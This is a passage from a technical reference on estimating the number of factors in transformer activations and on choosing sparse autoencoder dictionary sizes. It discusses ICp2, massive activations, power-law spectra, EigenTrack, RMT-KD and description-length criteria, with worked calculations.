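| ICp1 and ICp2 | Number of strong factors | Factors affect the whole table, and noise is only weakly correlated | Too few when factors are weak; too many when large groups of columns have correlated noise |
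| Onatski's difference rule | Position of the last large drop | Top noise eigenvalues cluster at one point | Too few in small tables; too many when a few noise directions stand out |
| Eigenvalue and growth ratios | Position of the sharpest relative drop | Factors are of similar strength | Too few when one factor dominates |
| Permutation parallel analysis | Factors above the noise edge | Independent noise, equally variable in every row | Too many with dependent noise or uneven rows; too few behind a giant factor |
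| Sign-flip parallel analysis | Factors above the noise edge | Independent, symmetric noise | Too many with dependent noise; too few behind a giant factor |
| Deterministic parallel analysis | Factors above the noise edge | Independent noise without heavy tails, and factors spread over many columns | Too many with dependent noise; too few behind a giant factor |
| Deterministic with deflation | Factors above the edge of what remains | The same, with few factors | Too many, sometimes without limit |
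| Rank PA | Factors visible in the order of the values | Independent columns of continuous noise | Unclear; unreliable with many factors of mixed strength |
| Gavish–Donoho threshold | Components that minimize recovery error | Independent noise of equal variance | Omits weak but detectable factors by design; too many with correlated noise |
| Block cross-validation | Components that best predict held-out blocks | Noise in one block does not predict noise in another | Omits weak factors by design; too many with correlated noise |

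## Do a network's activations fit the assumptions of a factor model?

Most rules for counting factors agree when the data contain a few strong factors that are easy to distinguish from well-behaved noise. Bai and Ng's theorem covers this case. It assumes a fixed number of factors that each affect the whole data table, noise that is only weakly correlated across rows and columns, no extreme tails, and a table that can grow in both directions. Transformer activations violate several of these assumptions, which changes what the estimated number of factors means.

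### One direction can hold almost all the variance

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the residual stream in the middle layers of ten language models. The first principal component accounted for between 70% (Gemma 2 9B) and 99.9% (Qwen 2.5 7B) of the variance. The cause is massive activations, a few values that are orders of magnitude larger than usual. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they occur in a few coordinates of the first token, or of other tokens with little meaning. These tokens are often attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention whatever the text is about. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens.

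This dominance rises and then falls with depth. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that massive activations appear only in intermediate layers, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they emerge abruptly in one layer. Delisle and Tan's figures for Pythia 160M, a small model with 768 coordinates, show this pattern.

| Place in Pythia 160M | First component | Second component |
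|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.7% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Layer 8 | 87.3% | 1.2% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 8.0% |
| After final normalization | 6.0% | 2.2% |

In untrained copies of the same network, the first component held only 4% to 5% at every layer, so training produces the dominance.

A rule that keeps enough components to explain 99% of the variance would keep one in Qwen 2.5 7B. A rule based on eigenvalue ratios would also keep one in layer 3 of Pythia 160M, where the first eigenvalue is 114 times the second. ICp2 works better because it compares each component with the variance left over from earlier ones. In layer 3, the second component explains 11% of the variance left after the first, far above the cutoff of about 0.9% for a table of this size.

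The choice of tokens can matter more than the choice of rule. Delisle and Tan recomputed the first component's share after dropping the first position of each text, and again after dropping special tokens such as the beginning-of-text marker.

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
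| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Even for Llama, the result depends on how the text is prepared. Without an added beginning-of-sequence token, the first component still explained 91% of the variance after the first position was removed.

Massive activations also fit poorly with the assumption of moderate tails. In GPT-2, about 1.4% of tokens had very large activation vectors. A direction that takes one high value at those tokens and zero everywhere else would have a standardized fourth moment of about 69, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, and an eighth moment of about 340,000, compared with 105. A real network's activations have finite moments, so these heavy tails do not strictly violate the theorem's assumption, but a table may have to be very large before the theorem is a useful guide. Bai and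 Ng's eighth-moment condition applies to the noise, so the problem is smaller if the first factor captures the very large values.

Whether ICp2 keeps a spike in the activations as a factor depends on scaling. Bai and Ng standardized every column in their simulations. If a spike consists of three coordinates that rise and fall together, standardizing gives each a variance of 1, and the three produce an eigenvalue of 3. For a table of 4,096 columns and a million rows, ICp2's cutoff is about 8.3 times the average remaining eigenvalue, so it would drop the spike. Without standardization, the same spike might hold 99% of the variance and be the first factor ICp2 keeps.

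A nonzero mean can add another factor. Some studies decompose raw activations without subtracting the column means, so a mean vector of length m contributes an eigenvalue of about m². *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) shows that such a direction can exist before training. In networks whose blocks have a single weight matrix and an activation function with a positive average output, such as one that sets negative values to zero, the blocks' outputs share a mean direction that builds up with depth. The second weight matrix in a standard transformer block removes this alignment at initialization. Subtracting one overall mean is not enough if the mean differs by token position, as it does when the first token has massive activations.

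An eigenvalue above the noise edge therefore does not necessarily correspond to anything in the text. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, studied the output of attention in a Qwen model with about a billion parameters, using the covariance between token positions instead of between coordinates. The leading eigenvector often lined up with the pattern of attention to sink tokens. Adding a learned gate to the attention output reduced both this alignment and the share of variance above the noise edge.

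### Spectra without a break

Delisle and Tan's data give little sign of a handful of factors followed by noise, even without the first component. After they removed it, the next 64 components left 52% of the remaining variance unexplained in Gemma 2 9B, 69% in Llama 3.1 8B and 74% in Pythia 6.9B.

Researchers often describe such spectra with a power law, in which the j-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/j^a. The exponent a sets how quickly the eigenvalues fall, and no particular j separates large eigenvalues from small ones. *Spectral Lens* (2026) fits power laws to centered activation covariances in language models of 12, 36 and 48 layers, and *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) does so for activations inside feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately.

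There are theoretical reasons to expect this shape. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives, under its assumptions, that the covariance of a model's token embeddings inherits a power law from token frequencies. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) prove that a layer with random weights nearly preserves the power-law exponent of its input when that exponent is above 1. Their layer is a mathematical model, not a trained transformer, but the result shows that a spectrum can remain smooth after a nonlinear step.

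Some networks do have a break between the directions that carry factors and the rest. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, the top 12 singular vectors contain almost all of the structure that corresponds to the known factors of the training data. That network was small, and its tokens were built from sub-tokens that the researchers could identify.

Evidence on how spectra change with depth is mixed. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that later layers of the residual stream needed fewer components to explain the same share of variance. *RMT-KD* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) found broader spectra in deeper layers of the language model BERT. These results may not conflict, because the models differ and massive activations alone can reduce the number of components needed to explain a fixed share of variance.

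### What ICp2 does with a smooth spectrum

Word frequencies fall roughly as 1/rank (Zipf's law), so a = 1 is a natural test case. Suppose the sample eigenvalues fall exactly as 1/j, with N = 4,096 and T = 1,000,000. The results below are calculations made for this reference from the ICp2 formula, not measurements of a network.

The penalty per factor in a table of this size is 0.002039, so component k lowers the criterion if it explains more than 0.2037% of the variance that remains. The sum of 1/j from k to N is close to ln(N/k), so the component's share is about

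1 / (k ln(N/k))

and the condition becomes k ln(N/k) < 490.9. At k = 147 the left side is 489.1, and at k = 148 it is 491.4. ICp2 therefore has its first minimum at 147 factors, which together explain 63% of the variance.

The spectrum has no break at 147. The next eigenvalue is less than 1% smaller, as the smooth curve implies. The criterion's minimum is also shallow, as its values show when the value at k = 0 is set to zero.

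| k | ICp2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.478 |
| 100 | −0.671 |
| 147 | **−0.685** |
| 200 | −0.673 |
| 1,000 | 0.197 |
| 3,570 | 3.109 |
| 4,091 | −0.552 |
| 4,092 | −0.773 |
| 4,095 | −2.154 |

The criterion rises from k = 147 to about k = 3,570 and then falls, because so few components are left that each accounts for a large part of the remainder, whatever its absolute size. From k = 4,092 onward, the criterion is lower than at k = 147.

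The number of factors ICp2 selects therefore depends on kmax. It selects 147 if kmax is between 147 and 4,091, and kmax itself otherwise. Bai and Ng's suggested rule gives a kmax of 16 or 20 for a table of this size, so under that rule ICp2 selects kmax.

Changing the multiplier on the penalty also moves the first minimum, to 439 when the penalty is halved and to 57 when it is doubled. Hallin and Liska's method looks for a range of multipliers over which the count stays constant, but when the spectrum is smooth, no such range is wide.

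Ten times as many tokens would raise the count only from 147 to 148, but width has a large effect. With the same million tokens and the same 1/j shape, the first minimum is at 83 for N = 2,048, 147 for N = 4,096 and 261 for N = 8,192, a rise of about 77% with each doubling of width. If the table had a fixed set of strong factors, the count would level off as columns were added.

### What a count means when there is no true number

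The 1/j table has no correct number of factors for ICp2 to find. If the average variance per column stays at 1 as the number of columns, N, grows, the eigenvalue at any given rank grows in proportion to N/ln N. That is slightly too slow for a strong factor and much too fast for noise, whose correlations must stay bounded. The largest eigenvalue left after removing any fixed number of components also keeps growing.

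Spectra with other values of the exponent a also don't split into r factors and a remainder of noise. If a is above 1, each eigenvalue of fixed rank grows in proportion to N, so every component is a strong factor and the number of factors has no limit. If a is below 1, each eigenvalue of fixed rank grows as N^a, so every component is a weak factor of strength a.

The number 147 still marks the last component, counting from the top, that explains at least 0.2% of the variance left by the components before it. Researchers could report it as a convention for describing a spectrum, as long as they fixed the width, the tokens, the scaling and kmax. But it is a poor measure of how many directions matter, because it can move opposite to an ordinary measure of concentration. The next table compares power laws with different exponents, again for 4,096 columns and a million rows.

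| Exponent a | Components needed for half the variance | First minimum of ICp2 | Variance explained at that minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 278 | 83 | 35% |
| 1 | 48 | 147 | 63% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 345 | 97% |
| 2 | 1 | 569 | 99.9% |

ICp2 keeps more directions as the variance becomes concentrated in fewer of them, because it compares each component only with the later ones, which are tiny in a steep spectrum. A researcher who used the count as a measure of dimensionality would conclude that the last of the four spectra was the most complex, although a single direction holds 61% of its variance.

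The first row may be the closest to a real model. An exponent of 0.8 would leave 68% of the variance outside the top 64 components, close to the 69% that Delisle and Tan measured in Llama 3.1 8B after removing the first component. Many different spectra could match this one figure, so the match doesn't show that ICp2 would select about 83 factors in Llama.

### Noise, neighboring tokens and fixed width

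In economic data, the idiosyncratic component includes measurement error and news about single companies. A network's activations have no comparable source of randomness because, apart from rounding, the text and the weights determine them. The remainder after extracting k components consists of all the smaller influences on the activations. If many of these influences spread over many coordinates, as expected under superposition, the remainder is correlated throughout the table. The noise edge is then a benchmark rather than an estimate of the network's randomness.

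Activations at neighboring tokens, which form adjacent rows of the activation matrix, are also dependent. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied directions in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Some track the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. Others stay active over long runs of tokens and switch when the topic changes.

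In theory, this assumption is less of a problem than the others, because texts have finite length and a researcher can always add more of them, which can keep dependence between distant rows weak. In practice, T overstates the amount of independent information. A million tokens from texts of 1,024 tokens come from only 977 texts. If every token repeated its text's values, the effective T would be 977, the ICp2 penalty would be more than four times as large, and the first minimum in the 1/j example would fall from 147 to 21. Real tokens lie between this case and full independence. Taking one token from each text avoids most of the dependence but requires far more text.

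The width N raises a different problem. An economist can extend a table of share returns by adding companies, which makes it meaningful to ask what happens as N grows. An interpretability researcher has three substitutes, none of them equivalent:

- A wider model is a different network, which may represent more things. *Spectral Lens* takes this view, placing the boundary between learned directions and the unresolved tail at a higher rank in larger models.
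- Stacking several layers side by side adds columns, but each layer of the residual stream contains what earlier layers wrote. Whatever was peculiar to one coordinate now appears in several columns and looks like a common factor.
- Random subsets of the coordinates come from the same network, but they can only make the table narrower.

Estimating the number of factors on subsets of the coordinates is a useful check. If the estimate barely changes between 2,048 and 4,096 coordinates, a fixed number of strong factors is plausible. If it nearly doubles, the spectrum probably has no break in the relevant range.

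### EigenTrack: distance from noise as a warning sign

Two methods apply random matrix theory to activations, and their papers report good results. If the noise model works in practice, it might not matter much that its assumptions fail.

In *EigenTrack*, Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) try to detect a language model's hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) while the model is still writing. At each step they take the activations of the most recent tokens from several layers, join the layers into one long row per token, and compute the eigenvalues. They summarize these in about 22 statistics, including the leading eigenvalues, the gaps between them and the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law. A small recurrent network, trained on labeled examples, turns the sequence of statistics into a risk score.

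The detection scores are AUROCs, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across seven models, the best version scored 0.82 to 0.94 for hallucinations and 0.86 to 0.96 for questions from an unfamiliar domain. On a Llama model with seven billion parameters, it scored 0.89 for hallucinations, against 0.87 for the best competing method. For unfamiliar questions on that model, it scored 0.924, a negligible lead over two simpler methods that had no labeled examples and scored 0.921 and 0.920.

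Ettori and colleagues argue that the Marchenko–Pastur law suits activations because layer normalization centers them and equalizes their variance, and because training leaves the coordinates only weakly correlated. But layer normalization subtracts an average over the coordinates of one token, whereas the law requires each coordinate to average zero over tokens. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use a variant that does not subtract an average. In the spectra that Delisle and Tan measured, one direction holds most of the variance, so the coordinates are also far from weakly correlated.

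The short windows make a close match even less likely. Thirty tokens and eight layers of 4,096 coordinates give a table of 30 rows and 32,768 columns. If the entries were independent noise, the table would have 30 nonzero eigenvalues, with the largest only about 13% above the smallest. The activations of successive tokens in a real text are far too correlated for the eigenvalues to be that close. Distance from the law can still be a useful statistic, since a detector can work if that distance differs between two groups of texts.

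The detector may have learned to recognize mismatched questions, because the researchers paired a passage with its own question for the factual cases and with an unrelated question for the hallucinated ones. A larger model judged the answers. The unfamiliar domain was European law, which differs from everyday questions in vocabulary and style, so the scores there may reflect those differences. Neither experiment removes any direction from the network, so neither tests whether eigenvalues inside the noise range are noise.

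### RMT-KD: compression with retraining

RMT-KD, a compression method that Ettori's thesis also describes, does remove directions. Ettori and colleagues train a network to a chosen accuracy, collect one layer's activations on a tenth of the training data, and estimate the noise edge. They insert a fixed projection that keeps only the directions with eigenvalues above the edge, and shrink the layers that follow. They then retrain the smaller network on the original task and on the outputs of the network before it was shrunk, and repeat the process on another layer.

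The method cut the parameter count of BERT-base by 81%, of a smaller BERT by 59%, and of ResNet-50, an image classifier, by 48%. The paper lists accuracy gains of 0.7 to 1.8 points in its comparison table but a 2% loss in its abstract. Either way, the compressed networks performed about as well as the originals on the tasks tested.

The estimate of the noise variance normally starts from the median eigenvalue, and the researchers then adjust it to fit the histogram of eigenvalues. Starting from a higher quantile raises the edge and removes more directions, so they tried a range of quantiles. Quantiles of 40% to 50% gave the best balance between size and accuracy, and accuracy fell sharply at high quantiles. Choosing a threshold for its results is sensible engineering, but it does not locate a boundary between signal and noise.

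Using the median eigenvalue as the starting estimate of the noise variance also guarantees a large count in a smooth spectrum, because half of all eigenvalues exceed the median and, in a table with many more rows than columns, the noise edge is only slightly above the noise variance. In the 1/j example, this estimate keeps 1,809 of the 4,096 directions before any adjustment to the histogram, while ICp2 keeps 147.

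Good accuracy after retraining is only indirect evidence that the original network didn't use the discarded directions, because a network that loses useful information at one layer can learn to send it through the directions that remain. It does show that a smaller network can do the task, which is what compression requires. Measuring accuracy immediately after each projection would help settle the question, as would retraining after a random projection of the same size. The language tasks were also narrow, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and a direction that is useless for that may be important for predicting text.

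Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, removed components from the attention weights of trained language models without retraining. Because they studied weights instead of activations, the result applies to activations only by analogy. Setting every component above the noise edge to zero reduced Mistral 7B to about chance level on three tests. The components below the edge, which are supposed to be noise, also contained much of what the models needed for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where chance is 25%. In Llama 2 7B, removing an equal number of components from below the edge did less damage than removing those above it, but still lowered the MMLU score from 46% to 33%. In Llama 3 8B, removing about 7,000 below-edge components from one type of attention matrix lowered the score from 66% to 25%.

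### Variance is not use

A criterion based on eigenvalues can at best find directions along which activations vary. Testing whether the network uses those directions requires an intervention. In a truncation test, the researcher keeps the top k components of a layer's activations, discards the rest, feeds the result back into the model and measures how much worse its predictions become.

Salfati (2026) ran this test on layers 3 to 8 of GPT-2 in *Variance Is Not Importance*. The measure is perplexity, which can be read as the number of equally likely options the model has for the next token, so lower is better.

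| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | About 99% | 524 |
| 256 | About 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Salfati found that discarding a thousandth of the variance tripled the perplexity. That fraction understates how much was discarded, because massive activations dominate the total variance. In Delisle and Tan's measurements of GPT-2, the first component held 97% of the variance and the next 64 left 54% of the remainder unexplained, even though all 65 together would capture about 98% of the total. A truncation that keeps nearly all of the total variance can therefore remove most of what distinguishes one ordinary token from another. Salfati's result is strong evidence against choosing k by total variance, but weaker evidence that the model depends on directions that are small by every measure.

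Salfati also compared the 128 directions with the most variance in a middle layer of Mistral 7B with the 128 that best predict the final layer's output. The two sets overlapped by 4%. Two random sets of 128 directions among 4,096 would overlap by about 3% on the usual measure, so variance was almost no help in identifying the directions that predicted the output. The method used to find the second set deliberately ignores the scale of each direction, which makes a low overlap more likely. It also measures linear prediction rather than the effect of an intervention.

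Delisle and Tan tested the first component directly. They replaced each token's value along it with either the overall average, which removes the component's variation, or the average for the token's position in the text, which keeps the differences between positions. The next table gives the unedited model's average loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) and the change in loss from each edit.

| Model | Unedited loss | First component deleted | Replaced by position average | Second component deleted | Random direction deleted |
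|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | +0.80 | 0.00 | +0.29 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.60 | +2.01 | 0.00 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.58 | +5.87 | +1.86 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.00 | +0.18 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

The first component is essential to the models, and Qwen's performance collapses without it. In GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, however, replacing its real value with a fixed one for each position works almost as well. In these three models, the direction with by far the most variance therefore carries almost no information about the particular text. Importance need not follow rank either, since deleting the second component hurt GPT-2 considerably, made no real difference to Qwen and slightly improved Gemma.

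Directions can also affect a model's output indirectly. Sun and colleagues examined a part of the residual stream that has large values but little direct influence on which token the model predicts. Removing one pair of directions there changed the model's confidence, largely through the normalization step that rescales the whole vector. A test of only direct effects on the predicted token would have missed this.

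Variance is also a poor guide to named properties. Over all eight tasks in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the truth direction's share of the variance ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so any cutoff between those values would keep it in some tasks and drop it in others. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the direction of the model's prediction was nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance, at 73 to 82 degrees in the final layer. This is weak evidence by itself, since a random direction in thousands of dimensions is also almost perpendicular to any given axis, but it does confirm that the main axes do not summarize what the model is about to write.

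Practical comparisons support the same conclusion. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that principal components did worse than most alternatives in recent benchmarks of steering and concept detection. They sometimes did better than sparse autoencoders at locating where a model handles a piece of information, but generally did worse than simple methods that use labels.

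## Can such a criterion set the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary?

Researchers still choose the size of an SAE's dictionary by rule of thumb or by trial. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses four latents for every activation coordinate and tunes the sparsity penalty until about 50 are active per vector on average. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of models that outline structures in medical images, compared dictionaries with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as coordinates. It chose 16 because the smallest dictionary had broad latents that were hard to interpret and the largest had many that were never active.

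Bai and Ng's criteria cannot replace these judgments, because the number of factors they select cannot exceed the number of coordinates. Their approach of adding a complexity penalty to a measure of misfit can still be used for dictionaries, provided the penalty suits latents that are inactive on most tokens. Such criteria exist, but the size they select depends on how much error the researcher tolerates and how they count bits.

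### The limit on a factor count

ICp2 counts principal components, and there can't be more of these than there are coordinates. It therefore can't return the size of a dictionary with more latents than coordinates, like that of the Gemma SAE described earlier, whatever kmax or penalty is used.

The ICp2 penalty is far too heavy for an SAE, even if a researcher tries to avoid this limit by replacing V(k) with the SAE's reconstruction error and k with its number of latents. For 4,096 coordinates and a million tokens, the penalty is 0.00204 per factor, which adds up to 33.4 for 16,384 latents. The criterion uses the logarithm of the error, so a dictionary of this size would score better than an empty one only if it reduced the residual variance to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the total, which no realistic SAE could do. Bai and Ng derived the penalty for factors that take a value in every row, whereas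 SAE latents are active in only a few.

### What the covariance leaves out

Changing the penalty would not be enough if the criterion still used only principal components, which depend only on the covariance matrix. Dictionaries of very different sizes can produce the same covariance matrix.

Suppose each activation is the sum of M features, each with its own direction of length one, and the feature values are uncorrelated with equal variance s². Suppose also that the directions form a tight frame, which means that they are spread so evenly that no direction in the space is favored. The covariance matrix of the activations is then

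s² (M/N) I

where I is the identity matrix. Every direction in activation space has the same variance, which is 2s² when M = 2N and 100s² when M = 100N. Nobody observes s² separately, so after rescaling the two cases look alike.

The same thing happens in a plane. Three directions 120 degrees apart, each carrying a feature of variance 1, give a variance of 1.5 in every direction. The five directions of a regular pentagon give the same result if each feature has variance 0.6.

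For a table of this kind with 4,096 columns and a million rows, all sample eigenvalues lie within about 13% of their average. Each accounts for less than 0.03% of the variance, far below ICp2's cutoff of 0.2%. ICp2 would therefore select zero factors for any kmax up to 4,000, whether the data came from 8,192 features or 409,600.

This argument assumes that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, that their directions are evenly spread, and that there is no noise. Real features probably violate all these assumptions, which changes the spectrum but does not make M identifiable.

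The eigenvalues differ if the variances are unequal or the directions favor some parts of the space. But the Schur–Horn theorem implies that for any covariance matrix and any M of at least N, some set of M directions carrying uncorrelated features of equal variance reproduces that matrix exactly. For example, the two-column table at the start had eigenvalues of 9 and 1. Two perpendicular features with variances 9 and 1 would produce them, but so would two features of variance 5 whose directions are 37 degrees apart, or three features of variance 3.33, one along the diagonal and the others 23 degrees to either side.

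A researcher could estimate M from the covariance by making further assumptions. If the directions were random and their variances equal, the largest eigenvalue would be about 34 times the smallest when M = 2N, but only 1.5 times when M = 100N. Unequal variances also spread the eigenvalues, so the estimate depends on the variances being equal. Training may also favor directions that are spaced more evenly than random ones, since even spacing reduces interference.

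Correlated features can produce large eigenvalues that ICp2 would count as factors. If a medical text makes several hundred medical features more active, their shared variation may appear as one strong factor. The factor count would then reflect the topic and give little information about how many features it affects.

### What sparsity adds

If the feature values followed a joint normal distribution, the activations would too, and their mean and covariance would describe them completely, so no method could recover M, however many tokens the researcher collected. Sparse features are far from normal. In the plane, if only one feature is active at a time and its value is positive, the activations lie on one ray per feature, three in the first case and five in the second, and a plot would show the number of features. With 50 active features out of 16,384, each activation lies in one of an enormous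 number of 50-dimensional subspaces. The covariance matrix averages over these subspaces, so it doesn't preserve this structure.

Compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, shows how useful this pattern can be. Shi and colleagues review a result that the number of coordinates needed to recover k active features out of M exactly is proportional to k ln(M/k), if the feature directions are known and suitably arranged. For 50 active features out of 16,384, k ln(M/k) is about 290, so 4,096 coordinates would be enough unless the constant of proportionality were above 14. Some arrangements make recovery impossible. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart sum to zero, so three equally active features produce the same activation as none.

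An SAE must also learn the directions, which is harder. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives conditions under which separately trained SAEs nearly agree. The reconstruction error must be low and the data plentiful. Latents that occur together must have directions distinct enough that their combinations are roughly as long as they would be if the directions were perpendicular, and these combinations must be varied. A researcher can use these conditions to judge whether the data determine a dictionary of a given size, but not to choose the size, because agreement is defined between SAEs with the same number of latents.

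### Description length as the criterion

The minimum description length principle (MDL) selects the model that transmits the data in the fewest bits, including the bits needed to send the model itself. A model that fits badly leaves large residuals, which take many bits to send, while a complicated model takes many bits to describe. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) note in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* that the earliest version of MDL is equivalent to BIC in large samples, so the principle belongs to the same family as Bai and Ng's criteria.

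With description length, the penalty for a latent can depend on how much must be stored to describe it. In a table of a million tokens and 4,096 coordinates, a factor needs 4,096 loadings and a million values, one for each token. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with an L0 of 50, the average latent is active on about 3,050 of those tokens, so it needs 4,096 decoder weights, about 3,050 values and a record of the tokens on which it is active.

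Ramírez and Sapiro developed their method for photographs, before SAEs became a standard tool of interpretability. They cut each image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and rebuild every patch from a few entries of a learned dictionary. Their total codelength is

L(E) + L(A) + L(D)

where E contains the residuals, A the coefficients on the dictionary entries and D the dictionary. They count the bits as follows:

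- **Coefficients.** For each patch, log₂ M bits give the number of active entries, and log₂ C(M, a) bits identify them, where a is that number and C(M, a) is the number of ways to choose a entries out of M. Each active entry also needs one bit for its sign and several for its size.
- **Residuals.** They send the residuals at the precision of the original pixels, so the receiver can rebuild the image exactly.
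- **Dictionary.** They store each weight to a precision of 1/√T, where T is the number of patches. An estimate from T examples is uncertain by roughly that amount, so further digits would mostly describe sampling error. The cost is about ½ log₂ T bits per weight, plus a term that depends on the weights.

The dictionary code also saves bits by predicting each weight from its neighbors and encoding the difference, which works because neighboring pixels resemble each other. The coordinates of a residual stream have no comparable order, so this saving would not carry over to an SAE.

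Ramírez and Sapiro search for the best size in two ways. The forward search starts with an empty dictionary and adds an entry along the direction where the residuals are largest. It then retrains the dictionary and repeats until the codelength stops falling. The backward search starts with a large dictionary and removes the least used entries as long as that reduces the codelength.

For a general set of photographs, the backward search started with 256 entries and kept 250. The code took 4.1 bits per pixel, about half the original 8. An earlier version of the method, in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle* (2010), also kept 250 entries, and 245 when the dictionary was trained with squared error. A backward search cannot return more entries than it starts with, so the starting size may have limited a result this close to it, just as kmax may limit an ICp2 estimate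 close to kmax.

The searches disagreed much more on a single standard image of boats.

| Search | Entries kept | Bits per pixel | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward, from the 250-entry dictionary | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 seconds |
| Forward, with full retraining | 34 | 5.19 | 800 seconds |
| Forward, with brief retraining | 20 | 5.22 | 150 seconds |

The codelengths differ by less than 2%, while the largest dictionary has more than eight times as many entries as the smallest. A patch has 64 pixels, so the backward search selected a dictionary with more entries than dimensions and the forward searches selected dictionaries with fewer. Strictly applied, the criterion selects 170 entries. But training finds only a local optimum at each size, and the codelengths are so close that the search method can affect the selected size more than the data does.

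### MDL-SAEs

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey applied the principle to SAEs in 2024, in *Interpretability as Compression*. They imagine sending a network's activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each token, the sender transmits the active latents and their values, which takes at most about

L0 (B + log₂ M)

bits, where B is the number of bits for each value and log₂ M is the number needed to name one latent out of M. At a fixed reconstruction error, a wider dictionary usually needs fewer active latents, so L0 falls as log₂ M rises. The best size balances the two.

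The paper's example is a published SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. At 7 bits per value, it needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 coordinates directly at the same precision would take 5,376. A dictionary could instead have one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one latent is active at a time. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but its formula gives 2,006, of which 1,999 identify the latent and 7 give its value. The SAE still has the shortest description, but the comparison favors it because it explains only 93% of the variance, while the alternatives are exact.

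Leaving out the bits needed to describe the decoder can make memorization look efficient. A dictionary with one entry for each token in a billion-token dataset would need only 30 bits to identify the right entry, far fewer than 1,405. But each token would also need its own 768 decoder weights, which add 5,376 bits at 7 bits each. Ayonrinde and his coauthors omit the decoder because its bits per token approach zero as the dataset grows. This is reasonable only if the dictionary doesn't grow with the data. Measuring the reconstruction error on new data also guards against memorization.

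Their procedure for selecting an SAE has five steps:

1. Set the largest acceptable error, either in the reconstruction or in the network's predictions when the reconstructions replace its activations.
2. Train SAEs of different widths and sparsities that meet this limit.
3. Round the latents' values as coarsely as the limit allows.
4. Compute the entropy of each latent's rounded values, which is the average number of bits an efficient code needs for them, and add up the entropies.
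5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

They tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with SAEs that all had a test error of about 0.015 and used roughly 5 bits per active value. The narrow dictionaries had many active latents, which represented small fragments or diffuse patterns. The very wide ones had few active latents, which resembled whole digits from the training set. A dictionary of intermediate size, whose latents resembled pen strokes, gave the shortest description. The paper shows the width of this dictionary only in a plot. The description seemed to start lengthening at about the width where unused latents became more common, but Ayonrinde and his coauthors did not test this systematically.

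The experiment shows that the criterion can have a minimum at an intermediate size and that the selected latents can make sense to a person. It is weak evidence about language models, because digits are simple images and the GPT-2 calculation evaluates only one real SAE. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, because it trains a separate SAE for every candidate size.

Some dictionary-learning methods avoid this by penalizing the use of dictionary entries during training. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for each entry's largest coefficient across the data. The penalty is zero only for entries that are never used, so the method can start with a large dictionary and stop using part of it. The paper interprets the penalty as the length an entry adds to the description. In *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for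 Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025), a related penalty concentrated the reconstruction of small photographs on fewer entries, and when the codes were very sparse, the reconstructions were more accurate than with the usual sparsity penalty. The researcher must still choose the relative weights of the penalties, which affect how many entries remain in use.

### What doubling a dictionary costs

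The following figures are calculations for this reference, not measurements of trained SAEs. Suppose a model's activations have 4,096 coordinates, an SAE has 16,384 latents with an L0 of 50, and a researcher wants to know whether to double the dictionary to 32,768.

Naming one latent takes 14 bits in the smaller dictionary and 15 in the larger, so naming 50 active latents takes 50 more bits per token in the larger one. A more efficient code, which identifies the set of active latents without recording an order, lowers both totals by more than 200 bits, to 486 and 536, but the difference is still 50.

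The larger dictionary also has 16,384 × 4,096, or about 67 million, new decoder weights. At 16 bits each, they take 1.07 billion bits, or about 1 bit per token when spread over a billion tokens. (The rule of ½ log₂ T bits per weight gives almost the same result, because it comes to 15 bits per weight when T is a billion.) The encoder adds no bits because the receiver does not need it.

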